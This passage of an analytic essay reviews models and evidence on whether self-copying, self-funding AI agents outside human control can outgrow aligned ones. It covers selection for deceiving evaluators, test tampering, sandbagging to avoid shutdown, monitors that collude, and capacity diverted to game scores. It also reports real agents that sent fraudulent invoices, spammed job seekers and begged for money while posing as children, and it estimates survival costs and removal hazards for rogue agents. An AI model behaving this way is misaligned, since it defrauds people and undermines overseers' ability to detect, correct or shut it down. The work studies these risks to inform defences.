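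Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and complete. Boudry responded in PNAS and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). According to *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), both sides regard uncontrolled evolution as a serious threat, but Boudry thinks Müller and his colleagues overstate how close it is. They answer with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against serious harm. This is a reason to act early, but it doesn't help us judge how near the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable thresholds for deciding when a deployment is evolvable enough to need controls. They would assess the whole system around a model as well as the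 model itself. That seems right, because a company can keep a model's weights secure while agents built on it start other agents.

### AI systems that design their successors

The neuroscientist Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies a case between breeding and ecosystem. AI systems design their own successors, while humans decide how much compute each one gets. If y is the amount of each program in the population, then

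y of program n in the next generation = the sum, over all parents m, of Q(n, m) × f(m) × y(m)

Here f(m) is the fitness of parent m, meaning the resources that humans give to its descendants, and Q(n, m) is the chance that m designs n as its successor. Humans choose f but have no control over Q, which depends on how the programs work.

In biology, most mutations are small and roughly reversible. A self-designing AI may produce a successor that has little in common with it, so Harris replaces the usual landscape of nearby variants with an endlessly branching tree. A lineage's long-run success depends on the geometric mean of its growth over many generations. For example, a lineage whose fitness alternates between 3 and 1 has the same ordinary average as one whose fitness is always 2. After ten generations, however, the first has grown only 243-fold and the second 1,024-fold, even though the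 first grew faster in half of the generations.

Fitness may not rise in this model, because programs can design successors worse than themselves. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, roughly one that keeps reproducing itself unchanged.

Competition can select for unaligned agents when people reward the wrong thing. If fitness is the sum of real usefulness and success in deceiving human evaluators, evolution selects for both. An agent with 8 points of usefulness and 2 of deception outgrows an honest one with 9 points of usefulness. Human control over compute doesn't prevent this, because the agents are deceiving the people who allocate it. Harris also warns that if human welfare can fall arbitrarily low, the outcome at maximum fitness can be catastrophic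 even when fitness usually correlates with welfare.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than human judgment. This would remove the reward for flattering an evaluator, but not the reward for tampering with the test. Many of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper in this way. The proposal also works only for tasks that a computer can score. Harris's model leaves out communication between AIs, and its programs don't adapt their designs to what humans or other AIs do.

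### Can prices contain machines that copy themselves?

In most of the economy, nobody allocates compute centrally. Firms buy whatever is profitable at current prices. Ely and Szentes ask whether prices could replace the breeder. In their model, a fixed supply of electricity runs machines whose output can become either consumption goods or new machines. Machines last for one period, so the economy has to keep replacing them.

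For example, suppose H machines using E units of electricity produce 9HE/(H + E) units of output, and the total electricity supply is one unit.

| Machines | Output | Needed to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Two machines are best for people. Each gets half a unit of electricity and produces three units of output. One unit replaces the machine, and people consume the other two. With eight machines, each produces just enough to replace itself.

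A machine's software is a number, h. The machine first makes h copies of itself, software included, and then uses its remaining output to make consumption goods. Its owner decides only how much electricity to give it. The aligned machine has h = 1. If a copying error produces a rogue machine with h = 1.5, it makes 1.5 copies of itself and 1.5 consumption goods. If each rogue gets as much electricity as an aligned machine, the number of rogues grows by half every generation, while the aligned machines only replace themselves.

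When buyers can see what software a machine runs, prices can stop rogue machines from spreading. In the example, half a unit of electricity costs 2. If nobody will pay for the rogue's copies, its owner can sell only the 1.5 consumption goods and loses 0.5 by running it, even if the machine itself was free. The owner therefore leaves it switched off, and the line dies out. Transparency doesn't guarantee this result. If buyers paid the same for rogue copies as for aligned ones, the owner would break even and the rogues would spread even though buyers could identify them. Ely and Szentes prove that some prices keep the efficient outcome stable, but other prices that are also consistent with that outcome leave it open to invasion.

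If buyers know nothing about the software, every machine sells at the same price and the rogues spread. In the important intermediate case, buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies a machine made. Suppose the error's probability density peaks at zero and falls linearly to zero at 0.1 in either direction. An aligned machine makes one copy, so it could have produced any reading up to 1.1, and buyers pay full price for machines in that range. A higher reading exposes a rogue. The table is for the harshest penalty, in which buyers destroy every copy an exposed rogue made.

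| Extra copies the rogue makes | Chance of exposure | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.095% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.495% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% |

Rogues decline in number if they make many extra copies but grow if they make only a few. Under this penalty, the growth factor is h × G(1 + a − h), where a is the largest possible error and G(x) is the probability that the error is no more than x. Halving the extra copies halves the rogue's advantage but cuts its chance of exposure to a quarter. The advantage is first-order and the penalty second-order, so a small enough deviation always gives the rogue a net advantage. Ely and Szentes show that this holds for any a above zero, however small.

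The only stable equilibrium is then the bottom row of the first table, where machines make only more machines and people consume nothing. A rogue can't invade this economy by copying itself more, since every machine already uses its whole output to make copies, and a machine that made fewer copies would die out.

### What the zero-consumption result depends on

Whether the efficient outcome can survive depends on the shape of the measurement error. Ely and Szentes assume that its probability density is continuous, so if the error has a limit, errors near that limit are very rare. If instead every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would expose a rogue with 1% extra copies 5% of the time. Such rogues would become less common, and the efficient outcome could survive. With a bell-shaped error that has no limit, prices have no effect, because any reading could have come from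 an aligned machine.

Buyers in the model also can't compare one piece of software with another. Real buyers can tell with near certainty whether a copy matches the original by comparing checksums, which are short numbers computed from the files. A tiny copying error is as easy to catch this way as a large one, so small accidental deviations lose their advantage. Checksums don't help when a developer trains a new model, or when an AI designs its successor as in Harris's model, because there is no approved original to compare with.

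The theorem also doesn't give the speed of the invasion. In the example, with errors of up to 0.1 in the monitoring signal, the fastest-growing rogue gains about 0.5% per generation and takes 140 generations to double its numbers relative to aligned machines. Making the signal ten times as precise slows this a hundredfold, so the fastest rogue gains about 0.005% per generation and needs nearly 14,000 generations to double. That would take more than 4,600 years with a new generation every four months, but less than ten days if agents copied themselves every minute.

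The end state is fragile. Once machines make only machines, a new machine is worth nothing and electricity is free, so owners are indifferent to whether the machines run. Anyone with another use for the electricity, even heating a room, would divert it from the machines. Ely and Szentes give humans control of electricity as a best case for humans, but nobody in their economy can use it for anything except running machines. I expect real owners would switch the machines off well before consumption reached zero.

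### When diversion makes useful work pay better

Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, is more optimistic about prices in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. Pinter keeps the agents' aims fixed and asks how far they act on them, whereas selection changes the aims themselves in the models of Ely and Szentes, Mohseni, Lo and Zhao, and Chassang. Pinter cites a December 2025 version of Ely and Szentes's paper, and the theorems above come from the January 2024 version, but Pinter's description of it as a model of self-propagating software under natural selection fits both.

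Each firm in Pinter's model gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. The agent uses part of it for useful work and diverts the rest, b, to something the owner doesn't want, such as passing a performance test without delivering working software. It chooses b to maximise

m × profit(A − b) + score(b)

where m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after possible disasters. Each further unit of diversion adds less to the score than the one before.

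Falling wages discourage agents from diverting capacity. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each additional unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives an agent that cares about profit more reason to do it. An agent that gives the score little enough weight may divert nothing, even though its aims differ from the owner's.

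This restraint works only on agents that value the firm's profit. If profit is removed from the formula, the agent diverts everything, whatever happens to wages. Pinter suggests that an agent might value profit because revenue pays for its compute. A self-funding agent would have that reason too, but it could also keep the profit.

In Pinter's model, diversion also raises the probability of a disaster that destroys part of the whole economy's output, such as agents at one company breaking into another's systems. The disaster reduces profits but does not change the agent's score. As it becomes more likely, useful work loses value relative to the score, so agents divert more, which makes the disaster even more likely.

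With strong enough feedback, the same economy can settle in very different states. The more diversion agents expect, the less they have to lose by diverting capacity themselves instead of doing useful work. In one of Pinter's examples, where a disaster would destroy 99% of output, agents' expectations match their behaviour when they divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The probability of disaster at these levels is about 14%, 83% and 99%, respectively. The middle level is unstable, because a small error in expectations grows until the economy reaches one of the other two.

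Small changes in the agents' aims can then have large effects. In this example, the low-diversion equilibrium disappears if the weight on the score rises by about 18%. The high-diversion equilibrium disappears only if the weight falls about 27% below its starting value. Pinter doesn't model selection, but if selection slowly raised the weight, diversion might increase only gradually for a long time and then jump. A market with little diversion today could therefore be close to that jump.

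Pinter finds that the wage channel weakens as AI replaces workers, but useful AI work also becomes more valuable because AI can do more of the tasks. In an example where the share of tasks that need human labour falls from 65% to 55%, diversion drops from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity, output rises by 5% and wages fall by 11%. The example assumes that firms install no more AI than before, and extra capacity could cancel the drop in diversion.

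The agents in these examples are also too small to affect wages or the risk of disaster. In reality, copies of one model may work for thousands of firms, so Pinter considers a single controller that directs the agents of many firms. Diversion by this controller lowers its clients' wage bills, which makes diversion more attractive, but it also endangers all of the clients at once, which makes it less attractive, and either effect can be larger.

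### Why more verification may not help

Owners in Pinter's model can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to score well with bad code. If all firms buy a little more verification than they would choose on their own, agents do more useful work, firms compete for workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable and so restore some of the incentive to divert. Each owner also gains less than expected because they assumed wages would stay the same. Without the shared risk, firms would buy slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off.

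The shared risk has the opposite effect, because a firm that verifies its agents makes a disaster less likely for everyone but gets only part of the benefit, much as in Catalini and colleagues' argument about hidden harms. People may gain or lose from extra verification, depending on which effect is larger. But they gain if firms pay for it by installing slightly less AI capacity, because useful output stays about the same at first, agents divert less, and the risk falls. On this model, regulators who want more oversight would do better to encourage firms to shift spending from capacity to verification than to require more verification on top of existing spending.

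In the version with one industry, firms also tend to install too much capacity, because each ignores its effect on wages and on the shared risk. With two industries, the result can reverse. If device makers install more AI, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so agents in software firms have more reason to do useful work. In one of Pinter's examples, this benefit outweighs the extra diversion among device makers, so a tax on device makers' AI would make people worse off.

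### How much diversion is there now?

Nobody has estimated Pinter's model from data on real agents. Instead, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to assess a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms over a year. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly probability of a common disaster is 0.1% to 1.3%. Feedback from shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, and none of the central answers allows a second, high-diversion equilibrium.

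This is weak evidence that diversion is low. Pinter points out that the low figures are largely an input, because the language models estimated what diversion would be without shared risk and the economic model added only the feedback. The language models were also assessing systems much like themselves. However, two of their 36 pessimistic scenarios imply disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. The exercise does show that the feedback matters little if diversion and the risk it creates are both small to begin with.

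### Several misaligned systems and one user

Customers can also discipline AI systems by consulting more than one. Pinter cites Collina, Goel, Roth and colleagues' *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026), which studies a user who gets advice from several AI systems, each misaligned in a different way. If some weighted average of the systems' goals is close to the user's goal, the user can do almost as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser. This works because information that helps the user also raises that average, so at least one system gains by providing it. For example, an adviser that earns commission on shares and another that earns it on bonds have opposite biases, and each has a reason to correct the other. Biases cancel out more easily when the systems are more varied. But if every system exaggerates the quality of its own work, no average of their goals matches the user's,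 and consulting another one doesn't help.

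## What does it cost an agent to survive outside human control?

In most of these models, a firm owns the machine and pays for its electricity. A self-funding agent must pay its own bills, and it keeps running only while somebody will sell it server time. The growth accounting uses a guess for this cost. In it, an unaligned agent earns as much as an aligned one (y = 100) and spends 8 on survival (s), and the removal hazard (λ) is unknown.

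With the other numbers unchanged, the unaligned population outgrows the aligned one if

s + 500λ < y − 82.5

where 500 is the price of a unit of compute. At y = 100 and s = 8, this gives the break-even hazard of 1.9% a month. If survival costs rise to 17.5, the unaligned agents can't afford any removals at all. If revenue falls to 82.5, they fall behind even when survival is free and nobody removes them.

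### What self-funding agents have earned

Real self-funding agents have earned almost nothing so far. For *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks in spring 2026. Each agent had a memory, internet access and a budget, and was meant to stop when the money ran out. The starting balance was $600, and none of the agents earned enough to continue before it was gone. From 9 May the researchers kept them running on $15 a day.

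The first sale came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a collection of essays by an agent called sami. By then sami had used up the $600 and about five weeks of allowance, roughly $1,200, so the sale covered about 0.4% of its costs. In a blog post, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife also describes an earlier $50 job, building a bot for a client in the second week. The post's spending figure assumes $30 a day, twice the allowance in the paper. An earlier post by sami gives about $870 by day 58, which fits the paper's $15 a day. If both sales count, income was still under 5% of costs. At the running cost of 60 used in the growth accounting, that would put y below 3.

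Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. The agents were good at tasks people gave them but much worse at finding work for themselves. Most websites are also designed for human users, with phone verification and CAPTCHAs. According to sami's blog, one writing platform banned the agent after about 30 days and another suspended its account. A marketplace for AI agents rejected all of its bids, and a second one produced no jobs. People had to create accounts for the agents and repair failures, so even this income depended on human help.

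Newer models did no better in two shorter trials. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an OpenAI model ran a small iPhone app business for 24 hours with a computer, $350 and unlimited use of the model. The business gained five users and no revenue. It lost $447, of which about $100 came from the agent's cash. In the company's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had no revenue and had together spent about $2,800 on model use and $360 on purchases. If the agents had paid for their own model use, the average one would have run out of money after about two days.

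The agents earned nothing in three days, but plenty of human founders would also have earned nothing in that time. Their methods are more informative. One agent sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, after email providers blocked it for sending too many messages. Another collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them until somebody complained publicly. Hendrycks argues that an agent with fewer scruples has more ways to make money. These agents tried some of those ways and ended up with blocked accounts and no sales.

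Other agents have survived on small payments from curious people. Agents can accept commissions on iLands, a platform where people set them up to run independently. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes hiring one after seeing its email asking a philosopher for freelance work. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a flood of agents begging for $20 and warning that they would otherwise be shut down, some pretending to be children. Someone who pays the first such agent out of curiosity is unlikely to pay the hundredth, so this income should fall as agents multiply. Build or Die, a platform where people deploy similar bots, publishes short obituaries for those that run out of money. One bot lasted 950 waking periods, or cycles, without a single customer.

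A few systems have reportedly done better. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would cover OpenLife's $15 a day almost twice over, but it is only one week's income, reported by the developer on LinkedIn. They also mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot that has a cryptocurrency wallet and was called a crypto millionaire in a BBC headline. Most such systems depend on one source of income, typically the launch of a joke cryptocurrency, and a change in a platform's rules can end that income.

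Qu and colleagues concede that agents are poor general freelancers. In the 2025 benchmark they cite, even leading agents completed only about 2.5% of real freelance projects to a professional standard. But they argue that an agent needs just one profitable trade and can shut down between jobs. This is a good argument that some agents will eventually cover their own costs, but a weaker argument that they will grow, because if a small niche supports one agent, a thousand copies will have to share roughly the same income.

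### Fraud as a source of income

An unaligned agent might earn more from crime. METR published the first detailed estimate of such earnings in 2024, in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Its main example is business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to trick a company into sending them money. METR calculated that agents with 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The paper found no decisive barrier to agents operating on a large scale, although its authors disagreed about how likely this was.

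If renting an advanced AI chip costs $2 an hour, $200 million a year would keep about 11,000 of them running. That would be an enormous operation for a criminal gang, but small compared with those of the largest AI companies.

The estimate depends heavily on the size of the market and the agents' share of it. The FBI counted $2.9 billion in reported American losses from this kind of fraud in 2023. Five percent of that is $145 million, so the estimate reaches hundreds of millions only if the market also includes losses abroad or losses that victims never reported. The 5% is an assumption about how well the agents would do against existing gangs and companies that check their payments more carefully. The agents would also keep less than they stole, because banks reverse some payments and the people who move stolen money take a share.

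Fraud also limits growth. A population that already has 5% of a market can grow at most twentyfold before it has the whole market, and the easiest victims would be gone long before then. Victims also have a reason to call the police, so an agent that raises y by stealing probably also raises λ.

### Bills that an owned agent doesn't pay

Qu and colleagues describe two loops that would keep a self-funding agent running. In the first, the agent earns money, pays for its model and servers, and keeps a reserve for bad weeks. In the second, it uses surplus money to rent another server and start a copy, which then supports itself. They place these loops on a scale of four levels of independence. A level 1 agent is a tool whose owner pays for everything. At level 2, the agent pays for itself but depends on one host, which can shut it down no matter how much money it has. At level 3, it has copies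 elsewhere, and at level 4, it can also revise its own methods when conditions change.

Moving from level 2 to level 3 costs money, because a spare copy either takes up a server that could otherwise be used to earn revenue or adds rent without adding revenue. An owned agent has less need for a spare copy because its owner can restart it.

Payment is another difficulty. An agent has no legal identity, so it mostly can't use ordinary banks, and Qu and colleagues expect it to rely on cryptocurrency and on suppliers that accept it. Some model services and server companies already do, but having fewer suppliers means less choice and probably higher prices. Without legal standing, an agent also can't sue a client who refuses to pay or a host that keeps its deposit. Agents are also exposed to fraud. One of the OpenLife agents accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with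 it before checking the sender, and another discovered that a marketplace offering work to agents was a scam.

An agent outside human control may not have access to the best models. Five of the six OpenLife agents used commercial models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and those developers could have cut them off. The sixth used a small open model that the researchers ran themselves. The agent must therefore choose between a better model that someone else controls and a worse one that nobody can withdraw. How much the worse model adds to costs depends on the length of the task. In the cost model for long tasks, reducing the agent's time horizon from 40 hours to 20 adds 9% to the cost of a four-hour task and 54% to the cost of a 40-hour task. If horizons double every four months, as they have recently, an agent with half the horizon is four months behind.

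Small disadvantages like these can add up to more than the unaligned agent's lead. I invented the assumptions in this table and chose them to be mild.

| Burden | Assumption | Cost per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer compute | 10% above the usual price | 6 |
| Spare copies | one for every ten that work | 6 |
| Weaker model | four months behind, on four-hour tasks | 5.4 |
| Unpaid bills | 5% of revenue never arrives | 5 |
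| Total | | 22.4 |

The lead disappears at 17.5. With all four burdens, the unaligned population grows by 3.5% a month before any removals, and the aligned one by 4.5%. An agent might avoid some of these burdens, perhaps by taking payment in advance or sticking to short jobs. But a 29% premium on running costs would cancel the lead by itself, and an agent wouldn't have to be very unlucky to face one.

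The loss from a hardware seizure can be much larger or smaller than assumed in the accounting, depending on whether the agent owns or rents its machines. An agent that owns them loses their full value, while one that rents loses the prepaid rent and any work in progress, and can start again if another host will take it. Renting makes each removal cheaper for the agent, but it also lets the host remove it without a court order or a police raid.

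### A fleet of servers that pays its own rent

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) tested the replication loop separately from whether agents can find work. Its program, EternalSeedBox, runs on a rented server, distributes freely licensed videos and controls a Bitcoin wallet. It follows fixed rules and uses no AI model. After a person sets up the first server, the program rents and installs all the others.

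Every twelve hours, each server checks its finances. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its remaining money to the richest server it can find and lets its lease expire. If it has less than 30 days, it buys more time. It creates a child if it would still have enough money afterwards to last

60 × (1 + c) days

where c is a "caution" setting between 0.35 and 0.9. The first server has a caution of 0.5, so it must keep 90 days of rent in reserve. A child receives 40% of the Bitcoin that remains after its parent has paid the setup costs, and inherits its parent's caution with a small random change.

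Dogariu and Pouwelse ran this software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace, with each simulated day lasting about 22 seconds. In the first run, the fleet had €10,000 and no income. It grew to 33 servers within 25 days, then stopped reproducing. The first server expired on day 49 and the last on day 153, and the median lifetime was 90 days. This is expected from the rules, because each server cost €98 for 30 days. The fleet could therefore buy about 3,060 server-days however it divided the money, or 93 days for each of 33 servers.

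In the second run, the fleet received income and lasted all 510 simulated days. It reached about 70 servers by day 60, doubling roughly every ten days. After that it varied between about 40 and 80, because the researchers stopped the income at 60 servers and restarted it at 40 to avoid overloading their computer. There were 268 births and 190 deaths. The total rent of €89,082 corresponds to about 27,000 server-days, so an average month had about 29 births and 21 deaths for every 100 running servers.

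The servers' death rate of 21% a month and the break-even hazard of 1.9% measure different things. Nobody tried to shut these servers down, so λ was zero. They died because they ran out of money, and most passed on what little they had left.

The researchers also set the servers' income generously, at ten times the rent, because their simulated Bitcoin network lost about half of all payments. Even so, about 160 of the 270 servers in the run's statistics lasted less than 80 days, a few of them because the run ended first. Payments were uneven, and a server that started poor could run out of money before its share improved. An agent in a real market would probably face larger swings on a much thinner margin. A population can survive these swings if its richest members keep reproducing, but an individual agent has to save money it could otherwise spend on compute.

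The experiment also gives some evidence on whether selection favours reckless growth. After day 200, servers with below-median caution produced about 50% more children than the others while income was flowing. When income stopped, they died at a lower rate, 0.66% a day compared with 0.88% for the cautious servers. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution, and suggest that the pauses were too short for savings to matter. The makeup of the fleet doesn't clearly support that conclusion, since on day 450 the most cautious third of the range accounted for 43% of the servers and the least cautious third for 40%.

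Storage on the experiment's fleet cost €241 per terabyte per month, about ten times the commercial rate of €20–25. That comparison overstates the premium for independence for an agent that also needs processors and network traffic, because the fleet's rent paid for those too, while the commercial rate covers only storage. Dogariu and Pouwelse think the fleet's only natural customers are people whose material other services refuse to host, and they leave open how those customers would pay.

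The fleet is less independent than one might infer from its population figures. All of its servers come from one marketplace, and each server automatically installs whatever code appears in one repository. Whoever controls the marketplace or the repository could stop the whole fleet at once.

### How often do people shut such systems down?

Nobody has measured the hazard rate λ for unaligned agents outside human control. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that agents have broken into other organisations' systems and out of their own test environments, but that full escape remained hypothetical in October 2026. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes runaway bots that researchers found on the internet, but estimating λ would also require knowing how many they didn't find.

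The best evidence on one extreme, where an agent's owner is searching for it, comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It concludes that the agents leading AI developers used internally in early 2026 could not have kept a sizeable unauthorised deployment running if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down, so λ would have been close to 100%. But nobody has the access to servers all over the world that a company has to its own computers.

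Botnets, which are networks of hacked computers that criminals control remotely, are the closest thing to evidence at the other extreme. Emotet appeared in 2014. Europol and police from several countries took it down in January 2021, but it was active again by November. Qakbot dated from 2008 and had infected more than 700,000 computers when the US Department of Justice announced its takedown in August 2023. If each takedown counts as a complete loss, the average hazard was about 1.3% a month for Emotet and 0.6% for Qakbot.

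Both rates are below the break-even hazard of 1.9%, but they are a poor guide to the hazard a typical unaligned agent would face. Emotet and Qakbot are famous partly because they lasted, and many other botnets are short-lived. Infected computers also drop out all the time as their owners clean or replace them, so a botnet has to keep infecting others. And the operators of Emotet and Qakbot were people, who could rebuild after a takedown, deal with other criminals face to face and live in countries that wouldn't extradite them.

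Botnets earn very little from each machine. The Department of Justice alleged in 2024 that the operator of 911 S5, which sold access to hacked home internet connections, received about $99 million between 2018 and 2022. The network included more than 19 million internet addresses, so that is about $5 each. Secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers also pays badly. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019), traced more than a decade of such mining and estimated that criminals had earned about $57 million in Monero, the currency they mined most.

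The security company Sysdig estimated in 2022 that one group earned $1 from cryptocurrency mining for every $53 it added to its victims' cloud bills. If an agent paid those bills itself, its revenue would be about 2% of its costs, below the OpenLife agents' 5%, so mining is profitable only when someone else pays. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reported in October that a malicious agent was recruiting other agents for a mining operation. Stealing computing power cuts an agent's running cost, k, to almost nothing, so it can survive on a very low y. But theft also raises λ, because the owners of the computers want them back.

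Taken together, these sources support only wide ranges.

| | Worked example | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, y | 100 | below 3 in the longest live trial; near 100 if clients treat the agent like any other; unknown for fraud |
| Survival cost, s | 8 | 8 to 17 with small premiums; at 40, an agent with y = 100 can't grow |
| Removal hazard, λ | unknown | about 1% a month for the most durable botnets; near 100% against an owner who is searching |

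Within these ranges, revenue makes the largest difference. At y = 3, the agent loses money from the first day, whatever the values of s and λ. At y = 100, s = 8 and λ = 1%, the unaligned population grows by 5.4% a month, faster than the aligned one. Raising s to 17 cuts that growth to 3.6%, which is slower than the aligned population's. As of late 2026, the documented agents all earn near the low end of the revenue range, so the danger depends on how quickly agents learn to find paying work and whether people get better at removing them in the meantime.

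### Does the hazard fall as agents improve and multiply?

Agents outside human control may become harder to remove. After its finding about early 2026, METR warned that more robust unauthorised deployments would become "substantially more plausible" within months. Qu and colleagues expect a level 4 agent to track its profits and bans, try changes, and keep the ones that work. They accept that cloud companies, platforms and governments can make such agents rarer, but argue that these controls won't eliminate them.

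The outcome of an economic competition depends on how prevalent unaligned agents become. If controls hold them to a thousandth of the world's compute, they have lost, even if they survive. Whether any survive may still be the right test for a security agency, since a few agents could do serious damage.

A large population could protect unaligned agents if investigators can remove only a fixed amount of compute each month. Suppose that limit is 100 units and, as in the worked example, the unaligned population grows by 6.4% a month before removals. A population using 1,000 units would shrink, because it gains 64 units and loses 100, while one using 2,000 units would gain 128 and grow. Above about 5,300 units, removals take less than 1.9% a month, and the unaligned population grows faster than the aligned one. On these assumptions, removing agents early is far more effective than removing the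 same number later.

Real capacity isn't fixed, though. A large fraud operation attracts more police than a small one, and banks and cloud companies spend more on defence when their losses rise. Each copy of an agent can also become easier to remove as the number of copies grows. Once a host can recognise one copy, it can search its servers for the others, so a lineage of 10,000 may be only slightly harder to remove than a lineage of ten. Agents that differed more from one another would be harder to find this way, but they would also share fewer of the methods that made the first ones profitable.

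Better models help both sides, but defenders usually get them first and have far more compute. Agents that can keep replacing their own model are the most likely to benefit from progress, and an agent that can't will fall behind quickly. If the horizon of the best models doubles every four months, an agent that can't download or steal a newer model for a year ends up with an eighth of its rivals' horizon. If its rivals then have a 40-hour horizon, its compute bill for a 40-hour task is nearly ten times theirs by the earlier cost formula.

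## When do sanctions and human help make alignment pay?

People can influence which AI agents spread by taking resources away from unaligned ones or by helping aligned ones. Two models from November 2026 calculate how much of either is needed before alignment becomes an advantage. Mohseni focuses on sanctions, while Lo and Zhao focus on the help people give after something breaks. In both models, AI systems spread according to the resources they have for making copies, regardless of their attitudes toward humans.

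### Sanctions against unaligned variants

In Mohseni's selection model, where variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, an aligned variant leaves a share x to humans and keeps 1 − x. An unaligned variant leaves nothing, but monitors detect it with probability q and take a fraction σ of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − σq. Rare unaligned variants can therefore invade an aligned population if and only if

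σq < x

If aligned variants leave 20% to humans, and monitors take 80% of whatever a detected variant has, the monitors must detect at least a quarter of the unaligned variants to keep them out. A sanction can be any loss that falls on unaligned variants, such as a developer retiring a model or a customer leaving.

The break-even hazard in the growth accounting comes from the same comparison. Removing 1.9% of the unaligned agents' compute each month is enough to cancel their lead because each unit of compute is worth more than 15 months of net yield. If monitors can take only one month's income, they have to catch far more agents.

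The condition gets harder to meet if AI systems do the monitoring. Suppose the monitors come from the same population as the agents they watch, and unaligned monitors report nothing. If z is the unaligned share of the population, the detection probability falls from q0 to q0(1 − z). With x = 0.2, σ = 0.8 and q0 = 0.5, the numbers are:

| Unaligned share, z | Detection probability | Expected sanction | Unaligned share then |
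|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 36% | falls |
| 40% | 30% | 24% | falls |
| 50% | 25% | 20% | stays the same |
| 60% | 20% | 16% | rises |

The tipping point is

z = 1 − x/(σq0) = 1 − 0.2/(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.5

Unaligned variants die out if their share of the population is below a tipping point, and take over if it is above. Taking everything from a detected variant, instead of 80%, raises the tipping point from 50% to 60%. Halving what aligned variants hand over raises it to 75%, so an owner who postpones payouts also makes the population harder to invade. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population, because their reliability doesn't fall as unaligned variants spread.

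Detection may also get worse as AI becomes more capable. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI, aligned or not, could keep running by deliberately doing badly on tests. Mohseni shows that all highly capable AIs hide their ability if hiding takes little effort, evaluators often miss it, and such AIs aren't too common. Tests then stop revealing which AIs are highly capable, and hiding gives no evidence about whether an AI is aligned. A rule for halting AI should therefore not depend on capability alone.

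The invasion condition compares a variant that leaves x with one that leaves nothing. A variant that leaves slightly less than x gains less but may be much harder to detect. Rogue machines spread this way in Ely and Szentes's model economy. Mohseni finds a related problem among AIs that all care about humans to some degree. Each would rather have another AI give, so an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. The more generous AIs stop growing, so the others gain on them. If even one AI with resources cares too little, what humans receive eventually falls to its pre-AI level or below.

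### How long do humans keep their leverage?

Sanctions work only while people can still take something away from an AI. Mohseni's other main result is about how long that lasts. Humans and an AI population bargain over one unit of resources, and the AI places no value on human welfare. Without human labour, institutions and infrastructure, it could produce a fraction θ of its full output, so human cooperation is worth 1 − θ to it. If bargaining fails, humans can also cost it a fraction γ of its full output. An agreement can leave humans better off than before AI only if

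1 − θ + γ > n

where n is the share of resources that makes them exactly as well off as before.

For example, if AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, humans need a third of them by Mohseni's formula. If the AI can produce 60% of its output alone, cooperation is worth 40% to it, so it can leave humans a third and still benefit. At 70%, cooperation is worth only 30%, and no such agreement is possible unless humans can also threaten the AI. If they could destroy 10% of its output, the total would return to 40%, although the AI would then be better off if humans didn't exist. If the AI later becomes ten times as capable and humans can do no more damage than before, their threat falls to 1% of its output and the agreement fails.

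Capability alone doesn't change whether cooperation is worthwhile for an AI. An AI that is a thousand times more capable but just as dependent on humans gains a thousand times more from cooperating, but it also gives up a thousand times more to do so. The claim that greater capability will make AI less dependent is an assumption in the model.

Humans may not get a good agreement even when one is possible. A weaker party can count only on what it would have if talks broke down, and that may be less than it had before AI. In a sweep of 16,384 combinations of parameters, human help was valuable enough for a good agreement in 62.3% of cases, but humans got one from an uncaring AI in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities. Leverage belongs to whoever controls what the AI can't get elsewhere. If several similar groups can supply it, they undercut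 one another until none gains from the trade. In one computed example, a 5% elite that controls chips and data centres stays above its old standard of living until AI is 92% independent, while everyone else needs the AI to be well aligned long before that.

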